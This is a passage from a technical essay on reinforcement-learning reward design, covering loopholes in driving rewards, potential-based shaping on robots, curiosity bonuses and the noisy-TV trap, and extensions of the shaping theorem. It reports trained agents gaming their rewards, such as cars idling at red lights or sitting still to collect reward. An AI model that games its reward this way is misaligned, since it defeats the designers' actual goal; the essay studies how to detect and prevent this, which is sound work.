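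For nine of the ten papers, the reviewers could also calculate the total reward for some simple drives. Seven of the nine reward functions gave more reward to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. This probably reflects weak crash penalties as much as bonuses, but it suggests that few designers had calculated these totals.

Even so, Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars. They suspect that designers had already tuned away the worst ones, since all eight research teams that described their design process had worked by trial and error. This tuning helps, but a reward tuned for one algorithm and training length may fail with another. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks, which are hard to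 apply to a task as complex as driving.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) later reported a loophole in the reward of Roach, a popular driving system. Roach's reward includes a term for driving at the right speed, and at a red light the right speed is zero. In the simulator, lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red one. Many of them eventually stopped doing this, but even the final policies slowed down as they approached green lights.

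The same study shows that whether a bonus helps can depend on the training setup. Its main measure was a driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. When each update used 256 samples, Roach's dense reward produced a score of 34, while a simpler reward for completing the route produced 21. With 1,024 samples per update, Roach's reward produced 2 and the simpler reward 38. On many routes the cars trained with Roach's reward didn't drive at all, because a stationary car still earned reward for its position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. So Roach's reward may have failed here without changing which policy is best.

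The simpler reward is given for each new part of the route the car completes, and is reduced for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the attempt. A car can't complete more than 100% of a route, so waiting can't increase its total reward. With 300 million samples of driving, and many more samples per update, the score rose to 64.

### Direct and potential-based terms on robots

Any reward for being in a state can be used as a potential instead, so the two methods are easy to compare directly. Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared them on a simulated running humanoid in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. The basic reward was for following speed and turning commands, with penalties for things like jerky movement and excessive torque. They then added three common terms that rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. They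 trained ten times with the basic reward alone, ten times with the terms added directly and ten times with the terms as potentials.

All three versions learned to run about equally well, though the potential-based version learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher on the basic reward. Its main advantage was that its terms worked over a much wider range of weights when the researchers varied each one from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large direct weights, the robot collected the bonus at the expense of running. The direct reward for an upright torso did the most harm because a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at normal weights, the direct height reward held the robot at an average of 0.596 metres, close to the specified 0.6, while the potential-based version ran at 0.639.

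The comparison isn't a pure test of the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left the potential undiscounted after finding that discounting it made training unstable. This adds a direct bonus of (1 − γ)Φ (see the previous section). The rest of the training used a γ of 0.99, so the robot still received a direct bonus, but at a hundredth of the potential's weight.

Robots trained on the basic reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both versions of the added terms corrected this, so the direct terms were not simply a mistake. If the designer wants straight legs in the finished robot, the term for straight legs is arguably part of the goal.

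More recent comparisons are mixed. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms to press buttons, open doors and operate kitchen equipment. They judged every version by the true reward, which the arm earned only while the object was in its goal position. A dense hand-written reward led to suboptimal policies for pressing a button, but it clearly beat their own potential-based method at opening a drawer and a door. Their method learned its potential from an AI model's judgements of which of two images was closer to the goal.

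They also tested a rival method that learned from the same kind of judgements but used the resulting score directly as a reward. It helped about as much as the potential-based method on two tasks and interfered with learning on three others. When they replaced the AI model's judgements with ones that were always wrong, the potential-based method still learned to open the door.

*MAPL* (2026), a method that trains walking robots from preferences, performed considerably worse on four tasks when its developers removed the potential-based form. But when they added that form to two other methods, training often became unstable or stopped improving early.

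This may partly explain why direct terms remain common. *FORGE* (2026), a system for agile humanoid movement, still directly rewards an upright body, a set height and particular hand movements. Engineers can see what such a term is for and can often correct a visible fault by adding one. For this reason, many consider direct terms easier to tune, though the humanoid study found the opposite when it measured sensitivity to the weights.

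### Showing that a term is harmless

Designers have good reason to use these terms. In NetHack, a dungeon game that *AI Finds A Way* also discusses, winning is so rare that an agent learns nothing from a reward for winning alone. A bonus that leaves the agent slightly short of the best possible return may be worthwhile if the agent would otherwise learn nothing. Many environments also have no loop that an agent can exploit for reward, or have a goal whose reward outweighs anything the agent could gain by delaying.

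Sometimes a designer can put a limit on the damage. Let V be a policy's true return and B its discounted total of bonuses. If π′ is the best policy with the bonus and π* is the best without it, then V(π′) + B(π′) is at least V(π*) + B(π*). Rearranging gives

V(π*) − V(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π*)

The true return lost can't exceed the extra bonus gained. For a bonus between 0 and b per step, the loss is at most b / (1 − γ), or 100b when γ = 0.99. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% on a goal worth 1, b must be at most 0.0001, which is probably too small to help much. Capping the total bonus gives a more useful guarantee, because the loss can't exceed the cap however long the agent delays.

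Without such a guarantee, the easiest check is to list a few possible behaviours, such as finishing promptly, circling, and stopping just short of the goal, and calculate the total reward each would earn. This requires no training. If circling earns more than finishing, the term is unsafe even if the early results look good. The check covers only the listed behaviours, so an unlisted one could still earn more than finishing.

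Training runs can add evidence if the designer records the true return separately. The true return should stay high when training continues well past the first success, when the algorithm uses larger batches, and when the bonus has several times its usual weight. The designer can also remove the bonus and keep training. Knox and colleagues point out that temporary shaping stops affecting which policy is optimal once it ends. If the true return then rises, the bonus was probably holding it back. If it doesn't change, that is some evidence that the bonus was harmless. This test needs a long run, though, because the robot doing the splits shows that a habit can outlast the reward that created it.

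The designer has to repeat these checks when the environment changes. The StarCraft reward might well have passed all of them against enemies whose shields didn't recharge.

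## Curiosity, novelty and the noisy TV

Novelty and curiosity bonuses should fade as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, until only the task reward remains. That works only if the bonus measures familiarity correctly. Most measures in use also respond to things unrelated to familiarity, and some of these never fade.

### How the bonuses work

The simplest measure is a count of visits. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a common bonus is

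1 / √n(s)

The first visit earns a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Counting works on a small grid but not in a video game, where the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice. Pseudo-counts address this by using a model that estimates the probability of each screen. If training on a screen barely changes the model's estimate for it, the model has probably been trained on many similar ones, so the screen gets a high count even though that exact screen is new.

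Curiosity usually means a bonus for prediction error. Alongside the policy, the agent trains a model f that predicts what it will observe after each action. The bonus grows with the distance between the prediction and the truth:

‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a the action and x′ the next observation. The function φ condenses an observation into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried several choices of φ across 54 simulated environments, most of them video games. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details accounted for most of the error. An untrained network with random weights worked surprisingly well as φ, and so did inverse dynamics features, which come from a network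 that learns to guess the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Scenery that the action didn't change doesn't help with that guess, so these features tend to leave out whatever the agent can't affect.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, doesn't predict the future at all. A network g with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network ĝ trains to reproduce that list:

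‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The numbers themselves have no meaning. The method relies on networks making smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar observation. As a check, the researchers trained ĝ on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros. Its error on another digit fell as they added examples of that digit to the training set.

Information gain is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works:

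entropy of beliefs before the observation − entropy of beliefs after it

Suppose the agent knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss reveals which, giving the agent one bit of information, and later tosses add none. If the agent knows that the coin is fair, every toss is as surprising as that first one, but none gives the agent any information about the coin. Calculating information gain exactly is impractical for neural networks, so researchers use approximations.

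Learning progress compares the model's error on an observation before and after an update:

error before the update − error after the update

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that pure noise earns no reward under this scheme, since observing it doesn't improve the model. The drawback is having to retest the model on transitions it has already seen.

### Four reasons for a wrong prediction

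Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error in their RND study and point out that only the first, too little data, makes the error useful as an exploration bonus. If an agent wrongly predicts what is behind a door, it may have opened few similar doors before. Second, the contents may be random. Third, the model may be too simple to capture the pattern, or may lack information, such as the position of a switch in another room. Fourth, the training procedure may have failed to find a good predictor that the model could represent.

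The agent can't tell which source of error it is being rewarded for. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) explains this using the standard division of expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. A curious agent should look for high variance, which more experience can reduce, but it observes only the total error. RND removes two of the four sources, because its target g always gives the same output for the same input and the designer can choose a ĝ that can match g exactly.

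### A television in the maze

The noisy TV is a thought experiment about the second source, randomness. A maze contains a television whose screen has 100 pixels. Each time the agent presses a button, every pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, so the average squared error cannot fall below 0.25 per pixel, however long the model trains.

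Suppose the bonus is that average. The agent also earns 0.25 on its first visit to an ordinary new room, but there the bonus halves with each later visit, so all visits to the room together earn less than 0.5. Pressing the button forever, with γ = 0.99, has a return of 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, and the agent would need more than fifty new rooms to match it. The room and the television are equally attractive early in training, but after a few visits the agent earns almost nothing from the room and goes back to the television.

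The television's bonus can also outweigh the reward for the task. By the rule from the previous section, any bonus above 0.01 per step outweighs a goal reward of 1, and the television's bonus exceeds that whenever its weight λ is above 0.04. Training a better model doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect model can't predict truly random outcomes, so the agent still receives a bonus for them.

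### The experiments of 2018 to 2021

These experiments established how each kind of bonus fails, though newer methods handle most of the traps in them. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in the games, so they built one in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Without a bonus, the agent never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus, using either random or inverse dynamics features, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently with enough training. In those runs, the television may have delayed the discovery of the goal without changing which policy was best.

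Inverse dynamics features protect the agent from a television that changes by itself, since the picture gives no clue to the agent's action, but not from one that the agent controls with a remote. A change of picture is then the best evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the features have to describe the picture well enough to reveal a change. The model has to predict those features, which it can't do because the next picture is random.

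Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural example of the noisy TV problem in Bank Heist, an Atari game where the player drives around a maze robbing banks. Each time the car leaves the maze and re-enters, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained only on curiosity with inverse dynamics features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

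The main test of RND was Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles and rewards are hundreds of steps apart. RND's average score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. A version that instead predicted the next observation scored 400. That agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through.

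Once the RND agents had collected all the rewards they could get reliably, they often stayed near dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive. If so, the bonus was measuring unfamiliarity as designed, but the agent had nothing more to gain from the skull. Death was also a fairly small loss, mainly the time it took to get back, because the researchers let the return from bonuses continue past the end of a game.

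Agents trained with RND also rarely found a strategy that the game requires, which is to save keys for later. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. The player needs two of the keys for the last two doors before the final room, and so has to leave easier doors closed and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus for saving keys wasn't large enough to make up for the lost reward.

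A fixed target doesn't protect RND from every noisy TV. In Mario and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. RND did badly when the photographs came from a large set. Each photograph has a fixed target, but the predictor ĝ has to learn many of them before its error on a new one falls.

Their own remedy was to train the model to predict its own noise as well as the next observation, and to subtract one from the other:

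squared error − η × predicted variance

The weight η sets how strongly the predicted noise counts. This method did much better than RND and both kinds of curiosity in the comparison when the photographs were present, but worse than RND and inverse dynamics curiosity when they were absent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the noise estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar observations, which are the ones an exploring agent seeks out.

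### Rewarding improvement

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), adds a second network that learns how large an error the previous version of the model would be expected to make after a given observation and action. The bonus is

log(expected error of the previous model) − log(error of the current model)

On pure noise the two are equal on average, so the bonus averages zero. Because of the logarithms, halving an error gives a bonus of about 0.69 whether the error was large or small. The second network matters because comparing single errors is unreliable. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that such a comparison can give a negative bonus even when the model has learned something.

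One of their tests used Mountain Car, the task of driving a car out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows what share of 100 regions of the state space the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
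| Distance from earlier states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Inverse dynamics curiosity fell furthest, as expected when the agent can trigger the noise. Subtracting predicted noise also worked poorly, despite its earlier success. LPM lost least, but several simpler bonuses explored more when there was no noise. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between LPM's runs.

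In a three-dimensional maze, LPM explored the most when there was a wall of constantly changing static, and also when an idle action brought up random photographs. Without either, a bonus for distance from earlier states did slightly better. Hou and colleagues also tested Atari games with and without noise, with the game's own reward included, and LPM did best in four of six comparisons. In Space Invaders, the method that did best without noise scored zero once the idle action produced photographs, while LPM's score fell by only 3.9%.

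### Estimating what can't be learned

Curiosity-Critic takes a different route. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, asked how much of the present error would remain if training continued indefinitely, and rewarded only the excess:

current error − critic's estimate of the error that will remain

The critic is a network trained alongside the model to predict the model's error just after each update. Its task is easier than the model's because it learns only how hard each observation is to predict, not the observation itself. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the bonus there stays high and the agent keeps returning, which provides more data to correct the critic's estimate.

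The test was a 30 by 30 grid in which every square displayed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each square always showed the same pattern, and in the other half the pattern changed at random on every visit. The agent received no task reward. The measure was how well its model predicted the fixed patterns after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent received a bonus for | Error on the learnable half |
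|---|---|
| Error above the true noise level, supplied by the researchers | 1.74 |
| Error above the critic's estimate (Curiosity-Critic) | 1.86 |
| RND error on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited squares | 5.59 |
| RND error on the pattern | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07, so the agent with the plain prediction-error bonus had learned nothing useful about the learnable half. It moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. RND did well when its input was the agent's position, which contained no noise, and badly when its input was the pattern.

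One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random, which supports Hou and colleagues' argument for averaging the errors. Random movement is a strong baseline on this grid, though, because no walls stop the agent from drifting into the learnable half. The Curiosity-Critic agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in that half, compared with 42.6% for random movement and 95.3% for the agent that received the true noise level.

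The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level in the random half by step 400, long before the model had finished learning. But early in training it also gave high noise estimates for learnable squares, because the model was still making large errors there. Something learnable but slow to learn might therefore look like noise for a while. Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tested the method beyond this grid, for example on camera images or with a television that the agent controls.

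### Asking several models

The third recent method approximates information gain. Suppose five models train on the same experience from different starting weights. For a fair coin, all five learn to predict 0.5. They still can't predict individual flips, but they agree, so a bonus for disagreement fades. They continue to disagree about parts of the environment with little data, so the bonus is high there. The existing method Plan2Explore uses this disagreement directly.

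Conditional information gain (CIG), from Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, also corrects for repetition within a plan. The agent imagines sequences of 15 steps and evaluates them before acting. With Plan2Explore, a plan that revisits the same uncertain junction at every step collects the full bonus each time. CIG gives step t the bonus

log(disagreement at step t + noise allowance − disagreement already explained by earlier steps)

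A step that would resolve the same uncertainty as an earlier one therefore earns only the minimum set by the noise allowance.

Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods on twelve tasks. In five of these, the agent's own actions could trigger noise. In two of the grid mazes, for instance, the action for dropping an object also changed the floor to random new colours. On all three noisy mazes, the success rates of RND, inverse dynamics curiosity and three other methods fell to almost zero. CIG and Plan2Explore still succeeded, CIG more often. CIG also kept nearly all of its coverage in a maze where a four-legged robot could change the colours of the walls.

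The results were more mixed in other tests. In a button puzzle where pressing the centre button gave the robot arm random new colours, RND kept most of its coverage and a rival hybrid method explored more than CIG. The researchers have no clear explanation for the hybrid's success. In the hardest grid maze, a method that rewards varied states had about twice as many successes as CIG without noise, but no advantage with noise. The researchers also tested CIG only with short imagined plans, and they expect it to become computationally demanding, and perhaps less accurate, over episodes of hundreds of steps.

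The results of this comparison are good evidence that CIG resists noise while exploring. But the agents never received a task reward during training, so the results don't show whether CIG's bonus would compete with one.

### Outside a few hard games

Making a novelty bonus resist noise is worthwhile only if the bonus helps. Much of the enthusiasm for these bonuses came from results on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taiga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and compared them with ε-greedy exploration, which occasionally makes a random move. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful advantage across the other hard Atari games. The methods that did best in Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy in games where exploration is easy.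 They suspected that changes in network architecture explained much of the apparent progress.

The original RND results gave early signs of this. Burda and colleagues tested RND on six games chosen for their difficulty, and in three they reported large gains over the same algorithm without a bonus. Scores were similar in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! neither agent found any positive reward.

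Curiosity looks more generally useful in the experiments where Burda and colleagues gave agents no game reward. Agents using inverse dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, breaking more bricks creates less familiar patterns, and losing the last life brings back the wall of bricks the agent has already seen many times. But random play is a weak baseline, and in some games curious agents scored worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to put points where a curious player would go. Factories and roads aren't designed to reward curiosity, so novelty and reward may not agree there as they do in games.

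More recent studies don't overturn Taiga and colleagues' finding, mainly because they tested something different. Hou and colleagues compared bonuses with one another in Atari, and the CIG study measured exploration alone. But the CIG study's easiest task suggests a similar limit. When a robot arm had only a few objects to discover, RND and Plan2Explore covered everything before CIG did, so the more elaborate bonus brought no benefit.

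### Information and its value

Even a bonus that ignores noise can lead an agent to learn less than it could. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then turns off a display. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, so inspection gives it everything it could learn from play and one more fact.

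Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policy under a standard surprise bonus always chooses play. The best policy under a count-based bonus does too, if the agent acts for at least 64 steps. A bonus for empowerment, which measures the agent's influence over what it will observe, has the same result. Better training wouldn't help, because these results are about optimal policies.

A subtler flaw in some bonuses for changed beliefs is that they can reward a partial answer more than a full one. Suppose 16 possibilities are equally likely, and the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities. Learning the answer at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to zero, for a bonus of 1.875. Ruling out half of the possibilities earns 1, and ruling out half of the rest earns another 1. An agent that stops there has earned 2 with four possibilities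 left. Total, undiscounted information gain doesn't have this problem. It gives 4 bits for the full answer and 2 for the partial one. Viteri and colleagues prove that this total always favours a strictly more informative policy when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent considers each of them possible.

More information isn't always useful, however. Lidayan and colleagues argue that curiosity bonuses stand in for the value of information, which is the increase in future true reward that an agent can expect from what it has learned. They define it for an ideal learner, one that makes the best possible use of its experience:

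value of information = expected return with everything learned so far − expected return with only the initial beliefs

The value of information is how much it raises the agent's expected return from the same physical state. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open only one. It can expect 0.5 if it has to guess and 1 if it knows the right door, so finding out is worth 0.5. Watching a noisy television may produce far more surprise than finding out about the door, but it has no value because it doesn't help the agent choose. Searching an empty part of a maze has value even though the agent finds nothing, because it leaves a smaller area to search.

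By this standard, the noise-resistant bonuses solve only part of the problem. If the television plays the same long film every time, the agent's model can learn it, so LPM, Curiosity-Critic and CIG would all give a bonus for watching it, although the film doesn't help the agent find the way out. The bonus would fade once the model had learned the film, which makes this trap less serious than endless noise. An environment with enough learnable but irrelevant detail could still waste a great deal of training.

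The analysis also explains why the opposite bonus sometimes works. Some designers reward an agent for being able to predict what comes next, which steers it away from harm in environments where surprises are usually dangerous. In a safe environment, the same bonus can leave the agent staring at a wall because the view is predictable.

Whether exploring is worthwhile also depends on what the agent would give up. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating reliably gives a reward of 21. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush has better food, but going there subtracts 5 from its reward and delays the next meal. If the caterpillar values later rewards enough, it should check the bush, because it can stay there if the food is better and return to the weed for good if not. If it discounts later rewards steeply, it should stay on the weed and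 eat. A simple novelty bonus would reward visiting the bush equally in both cases.

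## Bonuses that are learned or depend on history

The 1999 theorem assumes that the added reward F depends only on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it enters, so the same move always receives the same added reward. Novelty and curiosity bonuses violate this assumption by design. The count bonus 1/√n shrinks with every visit to a state, and the bonus in random network distillation (RND) changes as its predictor trains.

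When a bonus is learned or depends on history, its value for a given move depends on when in training the agent makes that move, so it isn't a reward function on states. Ng and colleagues' proof compares the best returns in two tasks that each have a fixed reward, but here the second task's reward changes as the agent learns. The other half of their theorem doesn't apply either, because it concerns whether a fixed potential could have produced a fixed term. So the theorem as it stands doesn't show whether RND or curiosity is safe.

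A designer can always lower the weight of the bonus until the bad behaviour disappears. But in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out that this may also remove the benefit, and that it generally gives no guarantee about the optimal policies. The alternative is to extend the theorem, which has taken several attempts and one public correction.

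### Potentials that change over time

The first extension lets the potential vary. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, add time to the formula:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in state s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in the next state s′. The guarantee depends on using the potential each state had when the agent arrived. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent enters a state with a potential of 0.5, which earns it 0.45. The designer then raises the potential to 2 before the agent leaves. When the agent leaves, the designer must still deduct 0.5. Deducting 2 would give the agent a net loss of 1.35 for visiting the state, after discounting.

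With this rule, the terms cancel as before, leaving only −Φ(s₀, t₀), which the agent's actions can't affect. Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can settle on a policy while its potential is still changing, and illustrated this with random potentials that never stopped changing. Some researchers had believed that the potential had to settle first.

They also proved that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, isn't equivalent to a choice of starting values for agents that keep their estimates in a table. Starting values can only reflect the potential at the outset, so a changing potential can keep steering exploration throughout training without altering the optimal policy. When several agents learn together, it may change which Nash equilibrium they reach, but not the set of equilibria.

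The proof sums rewards over a task that never ends, so it doesn't cover most games and robot trials. The formula also requires a potential, but most learned bonuses are rewards. A designer could use RND's error as the potential, but that would be a different bonus, because the agent would gain reward by moving from a familiar place to an unfamiliar one, lose reward by moving back, and get almost no reward for moving between two equally unfamiliar places.

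### The conversion of 2015 and its refutation

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let an expert write any bonus at all and still keep the guarantee. Their method trains a second table of values, Φ(s, a), alongside the agent's own. This table learns the discounted future total of the bonus with its sign reversed, so once it is accurate,

Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average. The method then uses Φ as a changing potential, and rearranging the equation shows what the agent receives:

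F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus

If the bonus is 1 on every step and γ is 0.9, Φ settles at −10 everywhere, and the shaping term is −9 + 10 = 1. A formula that looks potential-based therefore reproduces the expert's bonus. Φ must learn on a faster timescale than the agent's own values to capture the bonus.

The converted bonus did well in its first tests. In the 20 by 20 grid, where the direct bonus for moving right or down had led the agent into a loop, the agent learned considerably faster with the converted bonus than with no bonus. With the converted bonus, the agent could also reliably balance a pole on a cart after about 30 attempts, sooner than with any other kind of shaping in the comparison.

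In the last equation, however, the agent receives the expert's bonus on average at every step, so a bonus that changes the best policy when added directly should also change it after conversion. Only the way the agent uses its estimates can prevent this. Because Φ depends on the action, shaping shifts the estimates for different actions by different amounts, and the agent has to add Φ back before comparing them. Harutyunyan and colleagues derived that the amount to add back is Φ₀, the potential before any learning. They set Φ₀ to zero, so no correction seemed necessary.

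Behboudian and colleagues, with Harutyunyan among them, found the mistake. Φ₀ is the right correction only for the first action. At any later time t, the shaped estimates differ from the true ones by the current potential, so the agent has to choose the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a)

The researchers tested this on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a deliberately bad expert that gave 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even when it explored more at the start, but an agent using the corrected rule did. The original experiments had not revealed the flaw because they used only helpful advice.

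When the expert instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the correction made the agent learn more slowly than one with no advice. Shaping raises an action's estimated value using the potential at the time, but the correction uses the latest potential, which keeps becoming more negative if the bonus is positive. If an action gained 1 from shaping when Φ was −1, and Φ has since fallen to −3, the correction takes away 3, so the agent avoids the action the expert recommended.

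Behboudian and colleagues' own replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary values from the task and the advice values Φ separately, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero over a set number of attempts. After that the advice has no influence, so the usual guarantees for the learning algorithm apply. With good advice, PIES sped up learning on both the large grid and the pole. But the designer has to choose how fast ξ falls, and can't make the best choice in advance without knowing how good the advice is. On the four-square grid, the best results came from withdrawing bad advice over 5 attempts and good advice over 50.

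### When the episode ends

When an episode (one attempt at a task) stops after N steps, the shaping terms add a total of γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the agent has some control over the final state s_N.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is one step from the end. It can move to an end state with a true reward of 1 and a potential of 0, or to one with a true reward of 0 and a potential of 2. Both moves subtract the same potential for the current state, so we can leave it out of the comparison. The first move is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the second is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent chooses the second, which has the lower true reward, even though every shaping term has exactly the form that Ng and colleagues prescribe.

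Forbes and colleagues credit the fix to Grześ, who in 2017 proposed setting the potential to zero at the last step of an episode, whatever state the agent is in. In the example, this makes the moves worth 1 and 0 again. The rule covers tasks with several possible end states and episodes of different lengths, including those that stop at a time limit. It deducts the potential of the second-to-last state from the reward for the final move, so a potential of 3 there lowers that reward by 3, whether the agent succeeds or fails.

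This repair still assumes that the potential at all other steps doesn't depend on the agent's action. Forbes and colleagues noticed that this assumption is stronger than necessary. The two remaining terms, for the start and the end, may each depend on the agent's actions, as long as the dependence cancels in their sum.

### Taking the bonus back at the last step

Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then deducts everything it has received. Let F₀, F₁ and so on be the bonuses at each step. The added reward at the last step, N − 1, is

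−(F₀ / γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁ / γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2} / γ)

The divisions by γ make the deduction larger to offset discounting, since a later deduction counts for less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent earns bonuses of 1 and 0.5 before a final third step, the deduction is 1 / 0.81 + 0.5 / 0.9, or about 1.79. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses and the deduction are each worth 1.45, so they cancel.

This is potential-based shaping with an unusual potential, −Uₜ, where Uₜ is the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onward. Since Uₜ = Fₜ + γUₜ₊₁, the bonus Fₜ equals Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, which is the shaping term for that potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the same idea but had to learn an estimate of the potential. PBIM doesn't need an estimate, because before the last step the shaping term is just the bonus, and by the last step all the bonuses are known.

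An agent can still collect a bonus for watching an endless source of surprise, such as the noisy TV, but it loses all of it at the end of the episode, so every episode has a total discounted bonus of zero. At any point in an episode, the discounted bonuses still to come must therefore cancel those already collected, whichever action the agent takes next. Since the next action can't change that sum, the action with the highest shaped return also has the highest true return.

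The proof requires only that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later. RND and ordinary curiosity satisfy this condition, but empowerment generally doesn't, because it depends partly on future actions.

Forbes and colleagues explain that the bonuses help even if they all cancel, because the agent discovers them quickly and the deduction slowly. The deduction is slow to discover because it comes at the very end. In the meantime, the bonuses draw the agent into unfamiliar places, where it may find the real reward.

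The delay can also make the final deduction very large, because exploration bonuses are nearly always positive. With γ at 0.995 and a bonus of 0.005 per step, an episode of 640 steps ends with a deduction of about 24, while reaching the goal might be worth 1. The agent may learn that places it reaches late in an episode are bad and places near the start are good, which is usually the opposite of what exploration requires. The theorem implies that it can eventually unlearn this.

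Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average of recent bonuses from each new one. The adjusted bonuses and the final deduction both average about zero. Subtracting a constant at every step would normally encourage the agent to finish early, but the final deduction cancels that incentive too.

### Repaying sooner

The deduction doesn't have to wait for the end. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised PBIM to a family of methods that they call generalised reward matching. A designer chooses numbers m(t, i) between 0 and 1, each of which gives the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The reward added at step t is

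Fₜ − [m(t, 0)F₀ / γᵗ + m(t, 1)F₁ / γᵗ⁻¹ + … + m(t, t)Fₜ]

The shares subtracted for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, so that the full bonus is subtracted exactly once, and no share may be subtracted before the agent receives the bonus. Forbes and colleagues proved that any schedule meeting these two conditions preserves the optimal policies, given the same assumption about future actions. They also proved that for every potential-based term that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies, some such schedule gives the same rewards.

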